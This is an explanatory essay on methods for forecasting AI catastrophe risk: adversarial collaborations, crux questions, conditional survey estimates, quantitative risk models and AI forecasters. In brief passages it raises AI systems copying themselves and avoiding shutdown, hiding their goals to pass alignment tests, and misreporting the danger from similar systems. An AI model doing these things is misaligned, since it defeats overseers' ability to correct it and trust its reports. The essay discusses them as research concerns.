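The tournament had left open whether better discussions would bring people closer to agreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

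| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

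The ratio between the median estimates fell from 250 to 167. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. The institute had also chosen people with strongly opposed views, and unusually high or low answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again. The discussion may therefore have contributed little to the fall from 25% to 20%. People who start with moderate views might also learn more from each other than these 22 did.

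Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's summary of its own arguments, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

The groups agreed almost exactly that powerful AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans arrived. These starting points shape how people interpret new evidence, which may be why eight weeks of it changed the groups' views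 so little.

The cause of the near-agreement over 1,000 years is unclear. The longer-term question covered 900 more years and counted more outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Either change could have raised the sceptics' answer from 0.12% to 30%. Naming several bad outcomes could also have raised it, as unpacking often does. The sceptics expected AI to take over the direction of history eventually, and their date of 2450 suggests that timing explains a large part of the increase.

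The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. Most of their disagreement will therefore probably last until 2030, whatever METR finds.

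The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion about AI forecasts in general. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions, but adds that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often still disagree widely.

### Questions that could change an estimate

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) put more effort into finding such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it substantially. The team turned these events into 75 questions with written resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how they would revise their probability of extinction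 if it did or didn't happen.

A good forecasting question has an uncertain answer that would change the estimate. Suppose Lena gives extinction a 1% chance. She thinks a certain warning event is 20% likely, and would raise her estimate to 1.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.9% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 1.4% + 0.8 × 0.9% = 1%. On average, learning whether the event happened would change her estimate by 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 percentage points. Learning for certain whether extinction would happen would change it by an average of 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.98 points. By this simple measure, the warning event is about 8% as informative as knowing the outcome.

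Real questions scored lower on the team's measure. The highest-scoring one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and society would respond ineffectively, and it scored 6.3% of what complete knowledge would. The questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were still about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. That ratio is rough because there were only eight raters, who often had to answer very quickly.

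Experts and superforecasters would change their minds for different reasons. Superforecasters found concrete harms most informative. Experts also cared about those, but gave more weight to whether anyone had succeeded in aligning an advanced AI. Some discussions may therefore fail because people offer evidence that would convince themselves rather than the other side. All the experts in the study were highly concerned and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could come from expertise, opinion or both.

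The questions also show how specific definitions of "disempowerment" and "alignment" need to be. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year. People could check whether these things happened, but this definition would exclude a world in which everyone still votes but AI systems write all the policies.

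Another question resolves "yes" if no AGI that meets certain alignment criteria exists by 2070. The criteria include good results on the best alignment tests of the time and surveys in which experts say they believe the system is aligned. A "yes" could mean either that alignment had failed or that nobody had built AGI. A "no" would still leave doubt about whether the system was aligned, because a system that was good at hiding its goals might pass the tests and convince the experts.

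### Estimates that depend on the pace of progress

The LEAP survey asked about AI catastrophe in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the slow and rapid scenarios from its disputed three-scenario question and the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' medians under each scenario, and its later *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their unconditional medians.

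| Deadline | If progress to 2030 is slow | No condition | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The unconditional figures lie between the other two, as they should. Changing the assumption about just a few years of progress shifts the median for 2100 by a factor of five. Two experts who agreed about how dangerous each world would be could therefore give very different unconditional answers because one expected faster progress. Publishing the conditional figures would reveal this.

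The factor of five doesn't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. A world with rapid progress might also have more international competition or weaker regulation, which could themselves be dangerous. Panelists who saw both scenarios side by side might also have felt that their two answers ought to differ. Giving each half of the panel a different scenario would test whether seeing both affected the answers.

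Superforecasters were more worried than experts on at least one question. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Events of this size may well happen soon enough to score the forecasts, unlike the death of 10% of humanity.

Another question in the same wave shows how exact criteria can exclude an event people care about. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Most people who worry about dangerous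 AI would probably have considered it important whether it came before or after release.

Some structured exercises still have the problem of equal shares. In MIT FutureTech's Delphi study of 24 AI risks over the period 2025 to 2030, experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If an expert thought a catastrophic outcome impossible but gave 10% weight to an equal split, they would assign it 0.1 × 20% = 2%. That is more than six times LEAP's unconditional 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although the outcomes differ. Delphi feedback wouldn't correct this, because everyone sees the same five levels in each round.

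### Risk models and the IDEA protocol

Experts can also estimate the components of a risk, which are then used to calculate the overall risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) collect these estimates with the IDEA protocol, in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. They have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks. For each type of attack, experts estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. They make one set of estimates for attacks without AI and another for attacks using AI systems that reach a given score on a test.

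Suppose 20 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the damage rises to $400 million. Murray and colleagues ask for ranges rather than single numbers and have a computer draw thousands of combinations from those ranges, so the result is also a range.

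This is much less vague than "AI makes cyberattacks worse", and anyone who disagrees can point to a particular number. But the numbers could still be wrong. There is little data on damage caused by AI to check them against, and IDEA's success with starfish numbers may not carry over to attackers who adapt.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. The outcome and the test are both well defined, but respondents still had to judge how much an AI's ability to solve test problems would raise the risk of an epidemic.

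Researchers who build these models also have doubts about them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and shares a co-author, Malcolm Murray, with the cyber method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in the paper that engineers who model nuclear accidents can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI. A model that covers only the listed scenarios will therefore tend to underestimate the total risk.

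They also question the assumption that a model's numbers are independent. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose each of two steps has a 50% chance of success, depending on how capable the AI turns out to be. If the steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is 25%. If the same ability decides both, the chance is 50%. Ten numbers form 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would struggle to estimate all 45 relationships.

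Some participants doubted that superforecasters know enough to judge technical details, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of an attack. The deeper problem is that there are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model with experiments, such as measuring how much novice hackers improve with AI, and comparing several risk models that make different assumptions. If they all rank the same safety measure first, a government can use the ranking even if their damage estimates differ greatly. This is sensible as long as the risk models don't share the same flaw.

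### Asking AI forecasters instead

Researchers can ask AI forecasters hundreds of versions of a question without fatigue affecting the answers. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford's column calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. It uses the median forecast of four leading models. On 10 September the median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are well above the LEAP experts' 2% and 5%. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

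In the same announcement, the institute writes that Dario Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The institute specialises in exact forecasting questions and still made this substitution, so journalists will probably keep making it too.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but identifies two weaknesses relevant to AI risk. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as humans have.

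Language models' answers also depend on how people prompt them. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions with 38 different sets of instructions. The basic version only asked for a probability. Other versions told the models to start from how often similar events happen, to beware of overconfidence, or to imagine that the stakes were high.

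| Instruction | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Think in terms of frequencies | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Beware of anchoring | 44.1% | 11.9 points | +0.001 |
| Avoid a bias towards round numbers | 47.9% | 14.1 points | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

Only two of the 37 alternatives changed accuracy by more than chance could easily explain, and both made it worse. One of them, an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning (starting with a probability and revising it step by step based on evidence), made the models more confident without giving them more information.

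These averages look fairly stable, but even a modest change in confidence can matter for rare events. In log-odds, a forecast 19.9 percentage points from 50% is about 1.5 times as extreme as one 13.4 points away. If an instruction made AIRO's 6% forecast for 2050 more extreme by the same factor, the forecast would fall to about 1.4%. This is only an illustration, because Schoenegger and colleagues used older models on questions that resolved within months, and they varied the instructions rather than the description of the event.

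In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also search the web and choose their own sources. They can easily come across LEAP's medians or a list of p(doom) figures and shift their estimates towards them. The four models also learned from much of the same text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had never met. Jackson and colleagues also worry that a capable system could have reasons to misreport the danger from systems like itself.

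Researchers can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers, which they can't do with a human expert. They could ask each of AIRO's four models about the same catastrophe in percentages and in odds, with and without a list of routes to it, and with and without web access to published estimates. A thousand runs of each version would measure how much the wording affects these models' answers far more precisely than any survey has done for people, but would not show which version gives the right answer.
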